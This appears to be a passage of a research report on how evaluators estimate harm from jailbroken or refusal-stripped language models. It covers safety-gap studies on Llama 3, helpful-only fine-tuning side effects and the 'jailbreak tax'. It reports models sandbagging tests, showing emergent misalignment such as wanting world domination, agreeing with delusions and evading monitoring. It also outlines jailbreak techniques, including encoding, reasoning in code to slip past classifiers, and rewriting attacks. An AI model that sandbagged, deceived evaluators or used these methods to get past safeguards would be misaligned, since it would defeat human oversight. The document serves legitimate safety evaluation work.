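The helpful-only model could be more capable than the released model if safety training removed some of the released model's skills. A jailbreak gets past refusals, but it wouldn't restore lost skills, so the helpful-only score would overstate the harm from a jailbreak. Whether safety training has this effect is partly an empirical question, which researchers can study by testing open-weight models before and after removing their refusals.

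### Llama 3 before and after

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this for Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's weights). They made modified versions by fine-tuning and by refusal ablation, and took three measurements on each.

They tested knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They took whichever answer letter the model rated most probable, which gave them an answer even from a model that would have refused. To test compliance, they asked each model 283 open-ended harmful questions about biology, and an automatic grader judged whether it had helped. To test general quality, they had another model mark each model's answers to 100 trivia questions.

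They multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference that removing safeguards makes to this product:

$$\text{safety gap} = a_{\text{after}} \times c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}} \times c_{\text{before}}$$

Here *a* is accuracy and *c* is the compliance rate. The table gives the biology results, with gaps calculated from the rounded figures.

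| Llama 3 model | Accuracy, original / fine-tuned | Compliance, original | Compliance, fine-tuned | Compliance, ablated | Gap, fine-tuned | Gap, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% / 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion | 66% / 67% | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 8 billion | 73% / 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% / 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.49 | 0.66 |
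| 405 billion | 85% / 85% | 3% | 80% | not available | 0.65 | not available |

The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest, and Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that larger models carry a greater hidden risk. That is reasonable, but greater knowledge explains only part of the growth. Between the smallest and largest fine-tuned models, accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance by a factor of about 1.4, so nearly half of the increase came from the larger models complying more fully after the same kind of fine-tuning. The gap also dips at 70 billion parameters, but this doesn't mean that model is safer. Its original version had a weaker safeguard and already complied with 18% of the harmful questions.

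Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy at any model size. If Meta's safety training had damaged the models' knowledge, doing so might have restored some of it, so Dombrowski and colleagues infer that the training mainly suppressed compliance. In artificial experiments, models taught to refuse harmless questions also lost little capability. Wallace and colleagues found a related result for a safeguard applied much earlier. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. After the researchers removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model without that reduction, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. These safeguards could still reduce performance on long, difficult tasks, which multiple-choice questions can't measure. But there is little evidence so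 far that helpful-only models are stronger than the products they stand in for.

There is more evidence that helpful-only models can be weaker than the models they stand in for. The two modified versions of the 8-billion-parameter model had nearly the same knowledge, but the fine-tuned version complied with 73% of the harmful questions and the ablated version with 98%. An evaluator who had made only the fine-tuned version would have underestimated the model's effective dangerous capability by about a quarter. Fine-tuning also lowered the share of good trivia answers from 93% to 70%, while the ablated version got 92%. The fine-tuned version's loss did not show up in its multiple-choice accuracy. In the largest model, fine-tuning lowered the share of good trivia answers less, from 97% to 92%.

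Dombrowski and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, and the estimated effective dangerous capability of its smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, fell from 0.38 to 0.23 after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The original complied with 74% of the harmful biology questions and the fine-tuned version with 51%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 45%. Nobody would build a weapon with a model this small, but the result shows that an "unsafeguarded" model can be less dangerous than the original.

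In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that complied with nearly all harmful requests. The original model scored 84.6% on school mathematics problems, while the three versions scored 84.2%, 81.5% and 0.7%. A high compliance rate is therefore no evidence that a stand-in has kept the original model's abilities.

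### What else helpful-only training changes

Uplift also depends on behaviours other than refusing and answering well. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined what else changes when a model learns to comply with everything. The researchers tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two modified Qwen models, one of them called Jinx. They also trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models and found many of the same problems. As a control, they gave models the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless data. Those models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misbehaviour, so fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause.

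The unintended changes varied widely in size. Jinx often showed emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave worse in unrelated areas. It suggested dangerous or criminal acts in reply to ordinary open-ended questions, and said it wanted world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed misalignment much less often, mostly by saying it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the models complied with almost every harmful request, but helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 sometimes refused, as Opus 4.5 did to some extent. Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often disowned a harmful answer when the user later asked about it. Most of the models also agreed with users who described delusions.

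The researchers tested for sandbagging with simple arithmetic. They assigned the model a goal and let it find information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version, though the other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary versions or less. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the situation as a test and rejected the setup, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. This looks more like excessive obedience than resistance to the evaluators, so the model might not sandbag on a biology test that gives it no conflicting goal.

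These were tests of behaviour and not of uplift, so the effect on an uplift measurement is a matter of inference:

| Change | Likely effect on tests of the model alone | Likely effect on trials with people |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover refusals | Lowers the score, most of all on long tasks | Lowers it, though people can rephrase and try again |
| Sandbagging | Lowers the score | Lowers it |
| Regret after complying | Little on single questions | Lowers it if the model takes back good advice |
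| Agreement with false beliefs | Little, as the questions rarely contain any | Lowers it, because the user's mistakes go uncorrected |
| Emergent misalignment | Unclear | Lowers it if the model gives bad advice |
| Ignoring instructions to refuse | None | None |

Seven of the twelve entries point toward the helpful-only model scoring lower than the product would, which is the unsafe direction of error if its score is used as an upper bound. None clearly points toward it scoring higher. The main uncertainty is emergent misalignment, because a model that did harmful things nobody had asked for might score higher than the product in a cybersecurity task.

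Agreement with false beliefs deserves more attention than it gets, because it could make the helpful-only model less useful in reality, not just in measurements. If a novice misunderstands a step, and the jailbroken product corrects the mistake while the helpful-only model agrees with it, the novice does better with the jailbroken product. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and a person with a delusion is rather different from a person with a wrong idea about laboratory work. But automated tests would be unlikely to find the problem, because experts write the questions.

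The researchers tried two remedies meant to give the model a coherent helpful-only character instead of just a habit of complying. They wrote a "constitution" describing how such a model should behave. The first remedy added questions and answers about the constitution to the training, and the second also added invented documents based on it. Both reduced emergent misalignment and regret but had little effect on delusions. Both also kept compliance high while making the models more willing to refuse when a developer's instructions told them to.

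The invented documents also made sandbagging significantly more common than in the ordinary models or the other helpful-only versions. Some of these models occasionally underperformed without being assigned a goal, and in their written reasoning they cited a made-up one, such as getting deployed. The questions and answers alone are probably better for capability testing, even though the documents produced the more consistent character, because sandbagging lowers the score on an answer and regret expressed afterward rarely affects it.

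### Removing refusals and maximising capability

Even a helpful-only model that complied with every request and matched the product in every skill would only show what the product can already do. Someone who has the weights can also train the model to be better at the harmful task. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested both what the model could already do and what it could do after such training.

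Wallace and colleagues made one version of gpt-oss just to remove its refusals. It refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on a set of hard science questions. They made other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, by training them further on relevant tasks with suitable tools. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

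On long written questions about biological risk, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, experts scored about 20%, and the maximised version scored higher than the experts. Across the biology tests, most of the improvement came from the missing refusals and access to a web browser, and less came from new skill. The maximised version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data especially for this task.

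The two tests are easier to separate in cybersecurity, because the released model never refused any of the tasks. Any gain therefore had to come from greater skill, not from removing refusals. The extra training achieved little. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which training on hacking challenges didn't fix.

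OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group then concluded that even the maximised versions did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, to create known threats.

| | Helpful-only version | Capability-maximised version |
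|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model stops refusing | The model stops refusing and gets better at the task |
| Attacker it represents | Someone with a complete jailbreak of a hosted product | Someone with the weights, expertise and a large budget |
| Biology result for gpt-oss | Full use of what the model already knew | Some further gain, below experts at finding protocol errors |
| Cybersecurity result for gpt-oss | No change, as the model never refused | A slight gain, within the margin of error |

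The helpful-only version is the natural test for a jailbreak, because a user who gets past the safeguards of a hosted product still can't retrain the model. Companies that sell fine-tuning may be an exception. A maximised version would usually give a higher and therefore safer bound, but it requires extra training. For an open-weight model, a helpful-only test alone would give too low an estimate, since attackers can do that training themselves.

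Wallace and colleagues used the two tests in this way. In biology, they compared the maximised gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3, which they used as a proxy for the most an attacker could get from o3 with a jailbreak. The helpful-only o3 scored higher on nearly all their own biology tests. In cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. They didn't maximise rival open-weight models and so, as they acknowledge, they underestimated those models' worst case. This makes gpt-oss look like a larger increase in risk than it was, which errs on the side of caution for a company deciding whether to release it.

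Even the maximised versions don't show the most a model could do, because the training data were fairly small and left out some skills, and the tools were basic. A determined attacker could get further, but how much further is a separate question from whether the stand-in matches the product.

### Checking the stand-in

The most obvious check is to run both versions on the same harmless tasks, since the fully trained model won't attempt harmful ones. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on running an influence campaign, the helpful-only version fell well short of working on its own, and the fully trained model refused, so there were no two scores to compare. Harmless tasks of the same kind, such as planning an ordinary laboratory project or a permitted security exercise, let the evaluator see whether the helpful-only version has lost any skill.

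The format of the tasks matters as much as the subject. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the original on multiple-choice questions, at 73%, but scored 23 points lower on written answers. A test of short written answers might also miss a weakness in day-long projects. Small samples can hide a sizeable loss too. If both versions score 80% on separate sets of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way. Giving both versions the same questions narrows the margin, and so does adding more questions.

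Equal scores on harmless tasks also don't rule out problems that only dangerous content triggers. To find leftover refusals, an evaluator has to check the answers from the dangerous tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's February 2026 system card on one such check. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or signs of considering any of these.

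This is a sensible design because it looks for quiet failures as well as open refusals. If 250 of the 1,000 transcripts came from the helpful-only snapshot and the grader found nothing wrong in them, the true failure rate could still be about 1.2%. A rate that low matters mainly because refusals are likely to cluster on the most dangerous steps, which determine whether the model provides serious uplift. An evaluator should therefore count refusals on those steps separately. The grader can also overlook a crucial omission, especially without a good knowledge of the field. An expert would do better, but few experts have time to read 1,000 transcripts.

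Sandbagging is the hardest problem to rule out. Evaluators can read the reasoning a model writes before answering, and *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* used this reasoning to learn why some of its models had underperformed. But a model doesn't have to write its reasons down. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without detection when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that it would do so without instruction, but it means that when a model this capable writes reasoning with no sign of sandbagging, that is only weak evidence that it tried its best.

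An evaluator can also give the model the same task in a harmless setting and a dangerous-looking one. Much worse performance in the dangerous-looking setting would suggest sandbagging or hidden refusals. The comparison fails if the model recognises both versions as tests, or if the change of setting makes the task harder.

Further training can help check whether a model is holding back, without relying on reading its reasoning. If it is, rewarding it for correct answers should bring out ability it already has, and its score should jump. The gpt-oss cybersecurity result is mildly reassuring because training on hacking challenges produced no such jump. But a jump would be hard to interpret, since training can also teach new skills, which Wallace and colleagues were trying to do. The absence of a jump isn't conclusive either, because the training may have been too weak or too narrow to bring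 out any hidden ability.

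## How much capability does an attacker lose by using a jailbreak?

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, so a jailbroken product may be weaker than the same product in normal use. The helpful-only model that stands in for the product may also be weaker than it. If the jailbreak causes a large loss, a helpful-only score overstates the harm from a jailbreak, and small flaws in the helpful-only model don't matter much. If the loss is close to zero, the estimate is too low even when the helpful-only model is only slightly weaker than the product.

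Researchers measure the loss as the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here *A* is the model's accuracy on a set of questions, in normal use and then under a jailbreak. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has lost a quarter of it, so the tax is 25%, even though the drop is 20 percentage points.

The formula doesn't specify how to count questions that the jailbroken model never answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which gave the measure its name, counted only answered questions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided the number of correct answers by the total number of questions, so a missing answer counted as wrong.

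Whether unanswered questions are counted can change the result a lot. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. Under a jailbreak, it answers only 50 of them and gets 36 right. If only answered questions count, its accuracy is 72% and the tax is 10%. If all 100 count, its accuracy is 36% and the tax is 55%.

Capability loss can reasonably be measured with or without unanswered questions. An attacker can see a refusal and try again, so refusals mostly just delay the attacker, and it makes sense to leave them out of a measure of answer quality. But if the model gives no answer because the jailbreak has scrambled the question too badly for it to read, leaving those cases out hides a real loss. The questions that get through may also be easier than the rest, in which case measuring only answered questions understates the loss.

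### Empty jailbreaks

The idea of a jailbreak tax is slightly older than the name. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) investigated why published jailbreaks so often gave disappointing results. Researchers had claimed success rates close to 100%, but many of them counted any response that wasn't an outright refusal as a success. One attack had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

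"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" introduced a stricter grader, itself a language model, which gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. To check the grader, five people rated 1,361 responses. Looking only for refusal phrases gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while the new grader was off by about 0.01 on average.

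A low score under this grader could still mean either that the model was partly unwilling to help or that the jailbreak had made it less able to. Souly and colleagues separated these explanations with two experiments on 37 jailbreaks. In the first, they applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, an open-weight model trained not to refuse. No jailbreak could make Dolphin more willing, so any change in its answers had to come from a change in capability. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models also tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

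The first version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, from February 2024, reports that some jailbreaks cut GPT-4's score on MMLU from 78% to 35%, a relative drop of 55%. The drop was this large even after the researchers excluded responses that didn't choose a valid option.

Such averages can be misleading, though. When Souly and colleagues took the highest-scoring jailbreak for each of 313 forbidden requests, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three ordinary models they tested. An attacker who could recognise the best answer would have lost almost nothing. But the researchers had chosen fairly easy requests, ones that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so the scores don't show that an attacker would lose as little on difficult work.

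### Making models refuse arithmetic

A language model that grades answers about a dangerous subject may lack the knowledge to spot mistakes. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, mainly 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions. Models normally answer such questions without a jailbreak, so the researchers first had to make the models refuse them.

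The researchers made the models refuse in three ways. For Meta's Llama 3.1 models, they either instructed the model not to answer questions on the topic being tested or fine-tuned it on examples of refusing. The 70-billion-parameter model then refused more than 99% of the mathematics problems with the instruction and 95.5% after fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training. They had another model rewrite the mathematics problems as stories about crime and violence, with the same numbers and answers, and Claude refused 93% of them. The strange wording alone might have confused the model, so they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions to use as the baseline.

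They then ran eight kinds of attack on the models and graded the answers. The share of accuracy lost ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The largest losses came from attacks in which a second language model rewrote the request repeatedly until the target complied. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 93.9% of the school problems, so a 92% loss would leave it solving fewer than 8 in 100. The largest loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%, although several attacks got past its refusals more than 99% of the time.

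Three attacks barely reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's score. One told the model to disregard the instruction to refuse, another fine-tuned it to answer again, and the third filled the prompt with many examples of an assistant complying. These results show that teaching the model to refuse had not damaged its knowledge, because if it had, no attack could have restored the normal score. The loss under the other attacks must therefore come from the attacks themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues likewise found that removing refusals from Llama 3 hardly changed its accuracy.

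The low end of the range is weaker evidence of how much capability a real attacker would lose. Two of the three attacks that caused almost no loss require rewriting the developer's instructions or retraining the model, which a customer of a hosted product usually can't do. The third, which uses many examples, is more realistic, but it often failed. It got an answer to the biology questions less than 20% of the time, and the tax leaves out those failures because it covers only answered questions.

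Nikolić and colleagues also looked for patterns in the tax and mostly found none. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes, and the tax didn't reliably increase with problem difficulty. The rewriting attacks had their largest tax on the school problems, but one of them still removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems. Larger models didn't have a smaller tax either, though Zhu and colleagues later contradicted this finding.

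### The tax on newer Claude models

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic published tests of 28 jailbreaks on each of five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the large Opus 4.6. They also tested Opus 4.6 a second time with its reasoning at maximum effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers who had worked on real safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty or for specialist testing organisations, and the rest came from academic papers.

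The questions were harmless and multiple-choice. WMDP Bio mostly tests recall, while GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that need a lot of reasoning. VCT Text covers virology, ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols, and CloningScenarios contains long molecular cloning problems. For each combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting the model, such as asking it to reason step by step or to criticise its first answer, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the normal score.

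Averaged across the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. The table gives this average loss, or jailbreak tax, calculated from the accuracies Zhu and colleagues published.

| Model | WMDP Bio | ProtocolQA | VCT Text | Cloning-Scenarios | GPQA Diamond | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 30.2% | 31.7% | 31.1% | 39.5% | 33.1% |
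| Sonnet 4 | 13.7% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 11.3% | 20.7% | 27.4% | 23.7% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.9% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 4.4% | 11.9% | 17.3% | 17.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 2.3% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 24.5% | 5.5% | 7.7% |

The mean falls at every step, but the last row is very uneven. These are the accuracies behind it:

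| Benchmark | Normal | Jailbroken (mean of 28) | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| VCT Text | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |

The headline figure is the plain average of the last column:

$$\frac{2.3 + 0.0 + 6.3 + 24.5 + 5.5}{5} \approx 7.7$$

CloningScenarios supplies almost two-thirds of the total. Without it, the mean tax would be 3.5%.

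There are some grounds for treating CloningScenarios as an outlier. Every normal score on this benchmark is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions and that a score of 97.0% means 32 correct answers. With so few questions, and because the researchers kept the best of ten attempts, the normal score probably includes some luck. If the model's true accuracy were 90%, the tax on this benchmark would be 19% and the overall mean would be 6.6%.

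However, luck can't explain most of the gap. Letting the model think longer, at maximum effort, raised the normal score from 75.8% to 97.0% but the jailbroken average only from 62.7% to 73.2%. CloningScenarios is also the benchmark with long, multi-step problems, so it resembles an attacker's project more than a test of recall does. A developer who wants to know what a jailbroken model could do on real work should probably give the 24.5% more weight than the 0.0%.

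The average over the 28 jailbreaks has a different weakness, which is that an attacker will pick one that works and reduces capability the least. Most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their tax matters only as a guide to future attacks of the same type. Some elaborate ones did get past the classifiers often, but they reduced the model's capability by about a third. The strongest known attack on deployed classifiers reduced capability by only about 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. This last figure matters most for an upper bound, because a single working attack with a low tax is enough to remove the protection that an average tax seems to offer.

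Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that safety cases not assume that jailbreaks make a model much less capable. They want developers to lower their estimates of the uplift from a jailbroken model only after testing the particular model, jailbreak and task. This advice is inconvenient for their employer, because a developer could meet its risk limits with weaker safeguards if jailbreaks greatly reduced capability.

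### Why encoded text makes models worse

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the text, so the model has to decode the question before it can answer, which a weak model may not manage. In GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and correct answers. Opus 4.5 could read several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. This explains why Haiku lost about as much on simple recall as on most of the harder tests, since how much thought a question needs makes little difference if the model can't read it.

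Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, which found that models reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in code, even when they can translate that code accurately. An attacker may need the model to do this because an output classifier could recognise a harmful answer in plain language. So a capable model may lose very little capability when an attack disguises only the question, but it can lose a lot when the attack also disguises the reasoning and the answer.

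The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needs by comparing the models' normal scores when they answered at once with their best scores when they reasoned first. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio, 7 on ProtocolQA and VCT Text, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Across all the models, the tax averaged 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. For the three most capable models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ranking the benchmarks by how much reasoning helped gave nearly the same order as ranking them by tax. The match was weaker for Sonnet 4 and absent for Haiku 4.5. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because there are only five benchmarks, and they differ in subject, length and format.

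Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also tended to have a higher jailbreak tax, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This held among the jailbreaks without encoding too. How unusual the text looked had no clear effect. On CloningScenarios, where the questions are already long, the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), at least seven times as many as on any other benchmark. This added length may account for part of the large capability loss there.

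Conditions in the test were somewhat easier for encoded attacks than they would be in a real product. With several of the ten prompts, the model first reasoned about the encoded question and then received the answer options in plain text. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort most often did best with a prompt that instructed it to write out the decoded question before answering. On a harmful question, an output classifier could detect that decoded text and stop the exchange. Zhu and colleagues measured capability separately from whether an attack got past safeguards, so some of the highest scores may come from methods that real safeguards would block.

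### Do larger models lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters and found that the jailbreak tax was similar at all three sizes for most attacks. Zhu and colleagues found that the tax fell by more than three-quarters from their weakest model to their strongest configuration. Differences between the studies could explain this apparent contradiction.

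One likely reason is that they count unanswered questions differently. A small model that can't decode a question may give no usable answer. Zhu and colleagues count this as a loss, which disappears once a larger model can read the text. Nikolić and colleagues would have left these failures out of the small model's tax, so the larger model's better reading wouldn't have shown up as an improvement. In the example with 100 questions, suppose a larger model with the same normal score answers all 100 under the jailbreak and gets 72 right. Both models have a tax of 10% if only answered questions count, but if all questions count, the tax falls from 55% for the small model to 10% for the larger one.

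The two studies also used different attacks. Every jailbreak in the newer study follows a fixed template, and those that encode the question keep all its information, so a good enough model can recover it. In the older study, the attacks that reduced capability most had a second model rewrite the request. Nikolić and colleagues told that model to change only the context around the question, but rewriting can still drop a number or bury the question in a story. If the rewrite leaves out a necessary fact, the target model can't recover it, however capable it is.

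Finally, the two sets of models hardly overlap in ability. The largest Llama model normally scored 82.8% on the biology questions, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study, scored 82.2% on questions from the same collection. This comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts and perhaps different selections of questions. Both papers' results would fit a jailbreak tax that stays flat up to about this level of ability and then falls. The newer models also reason at length before they answer, so they can decode the text before thinking about the question.

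Better decoding can't fully explain why the capability loss fell in the newer study, because the loss from jailbreaks without encoding also fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed in single digits from then on. Zhu and colleagues don't know why. Their result is the better guide to the models that companies sell now, since it covers newer models, more attacks and better prompting. The older study still shows that some attacks do damage that greater capability doesn't repair.

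Neither study shows what happens as models continue to improve. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, and the trend suggests a smaller jailbreak tax for them on short questions. The results on CloningScenarios make that forecast less certain. The strongest configuration had a higher tax there than Opus 4.5, and than Opus 4.6 with less reasoning, although its jailbroken score was still the highest of any model's. For an estimate of harm, what the jailbroken model can do matters more than the percentage it has lost. Jailbroken scores rose or held steady with each more capable model on every benchmark, apart from one fall of about one point on one of them.

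### Long tasks

An attacker with a large project needs more than answers to single questions. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on an internal set of 30 open-ended agentic tasks in biology, in which the model could hand parts of the work to copies of itself. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 and nine of the jailbreaks, five with encoding and four without.

Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. The nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, to about 35%. The reductions ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and all but the smallest were greater than 10%. The attack that had barely reduced performance on short questions reduced the agent's score much more. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their adaptation of the attack, which interfered with the task instructions, and expect that a real attacker would fix the problem.

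Small losses build up over a long project, just as leftover refusals do. Suppose a jailbreak cuts the chance of getting each step right by 7.7%, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. After ten steps, the chance of success is 45% (0.923 to the power of 10) of what it would have been without the jailbreak. The loss reaches about 40% after six or seven steps. This example is simplified, since agents can notice and correct mistakes, but it shows how the loss measured on single questions may understate the loss on long projects.

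Zhu and colleagues don't trust the 40% as an estimate of what a skilled attacker would lose. When they first tried the encoded jailbreaks unchanged, the agent decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain language, which a monitor would have noticed. They then told the agent to stay in code throughout and gave it examples, but only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns remained in code, depending on the encoding. The result therefore comes from an agent that only partly followed an awkward instruction, and the attack wouldn't have worked in practice because a real monitor would have flagged the plain-language parts.

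It's unclear whether the figure is too high or too low. An agent that kept entirely to the code might have done worse, since reasoning in code is hard. A better-designed attack might have preserved much more of the agent's ability. The result for any one attack is also rough, since each jailbreak was tested on 30 tasks.

Earlier evidence on long tasks suggests a smaller loss. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of multi-step harmful tasks, found that a jailbreak did little damage to the models' performance. But it tested only one attack and relied partly on a language model to judge matters such as whether a message was convincing. Published losses on agentic work therefore range from very little to about three-quarters, depending on the attack, and a developer can't safely assume either extreme.

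### Harmless questions and the wrong baseline

All the grading with known answers relies on harmless proxy tasks. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that a jailbreak degrades harmful and harmless answers equally. This could be wrong because a safety-trained model might comply only partly with a harmful request, by leaving out a step or keeping the answer vague. A harmless biology question should not trigger this, so the proxies may understate the jailbreak tax. The older study's method is better here because its models had learned to refuse the test questions. However, a model that refuses arithmetic because of an instruction may behave differently from one with deep safety training.

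Multiple-choice tests also understate the damage, because a model that couldn't read the questions would still get about a quarter of them right if each had four options, as WMDP's do. Subtracting 25 points from each accuracy before calculating the tax corrects for this guessing. Haiku 4.5's tax on WMDP Bio then rises from 33% to 47%, and that of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rises from 2.3% to 3.2%. The correction widens the gap between the models but hardly changes the result for Opus 4.6. An attacker who needs written instructions, however, can't get a quarter of a long procedure right by guessing.

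Zhu and colleagues also used the answer key to choose the best of the ten prompts. An attacker with a harmful question has no key and may not know which answer is best. No single prompt came first in more than about a fifth of the 840 combinations of model, benchmark and jailbreak, and using one fixed prompt would have lowered the jailbroken score by several points for most jailbreaks. But they chose the best prompt for the normal scores too, so the advantage partly cancels out in the tax. Attackers can also learn which prompts work by trying them on questions whose answers they can check. Choosing the best prompt is a sensible way to estimate the most that someone could get from a jailbroken model, though it overstates what a typical user would get.

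The baseline is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the tax to adjust a helpful-only score. In the question tests, Zhu and colleagues compared each safety-trained Claude model under a jailbreak with the same model answering harmless questions normally, not with its helpful-only counterpart. The 7.7% is therefore the gap between the jailbroken product and the normal product, but a developer who relies on a helpful-only test needs the gap between the jailbroken product and the helpful-only version.

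A helpful-only model can score lower than the jailbroken product. Suppose the product would score 80% on a test and its helpful-only version scores 72%, because the helpful-only training reduced its score by a tenth. With a jailbreak tax of 7.7%, the jailbroken product would score about 74%, so the helpful-only score would be too low to serve as an upper bound. With a tax of 33%, like Haiku 4.5's, the jailbroken product would score about 54%, well below the helpful-only version.

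Removing refusals can cause losses of that size. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of removing them from open-weight models. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a fine-tuning method lowered scores on seven general benchmarks by 11.8% on average, while a method that edits the weights directly lowered them by 0.6%. Most of the damage from fine-tuning was in following precise instructions, where the score fell from 86.8% to 54.7%. A helpful-only model with as much damage as the fine-tuned one would have lost more capability than Opus 4.6 lost to the average jailbreak. However, these figures come from one small model, and Anthropic may well make its helpful-only versions more carefully.

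The agentic test compared a helpful-only model with and without a jailbreak. It measured how much capability the jailbreak removes from a model that would comply without one, so it doesn't show how a jailbroken product compares with the helpful-only version either.

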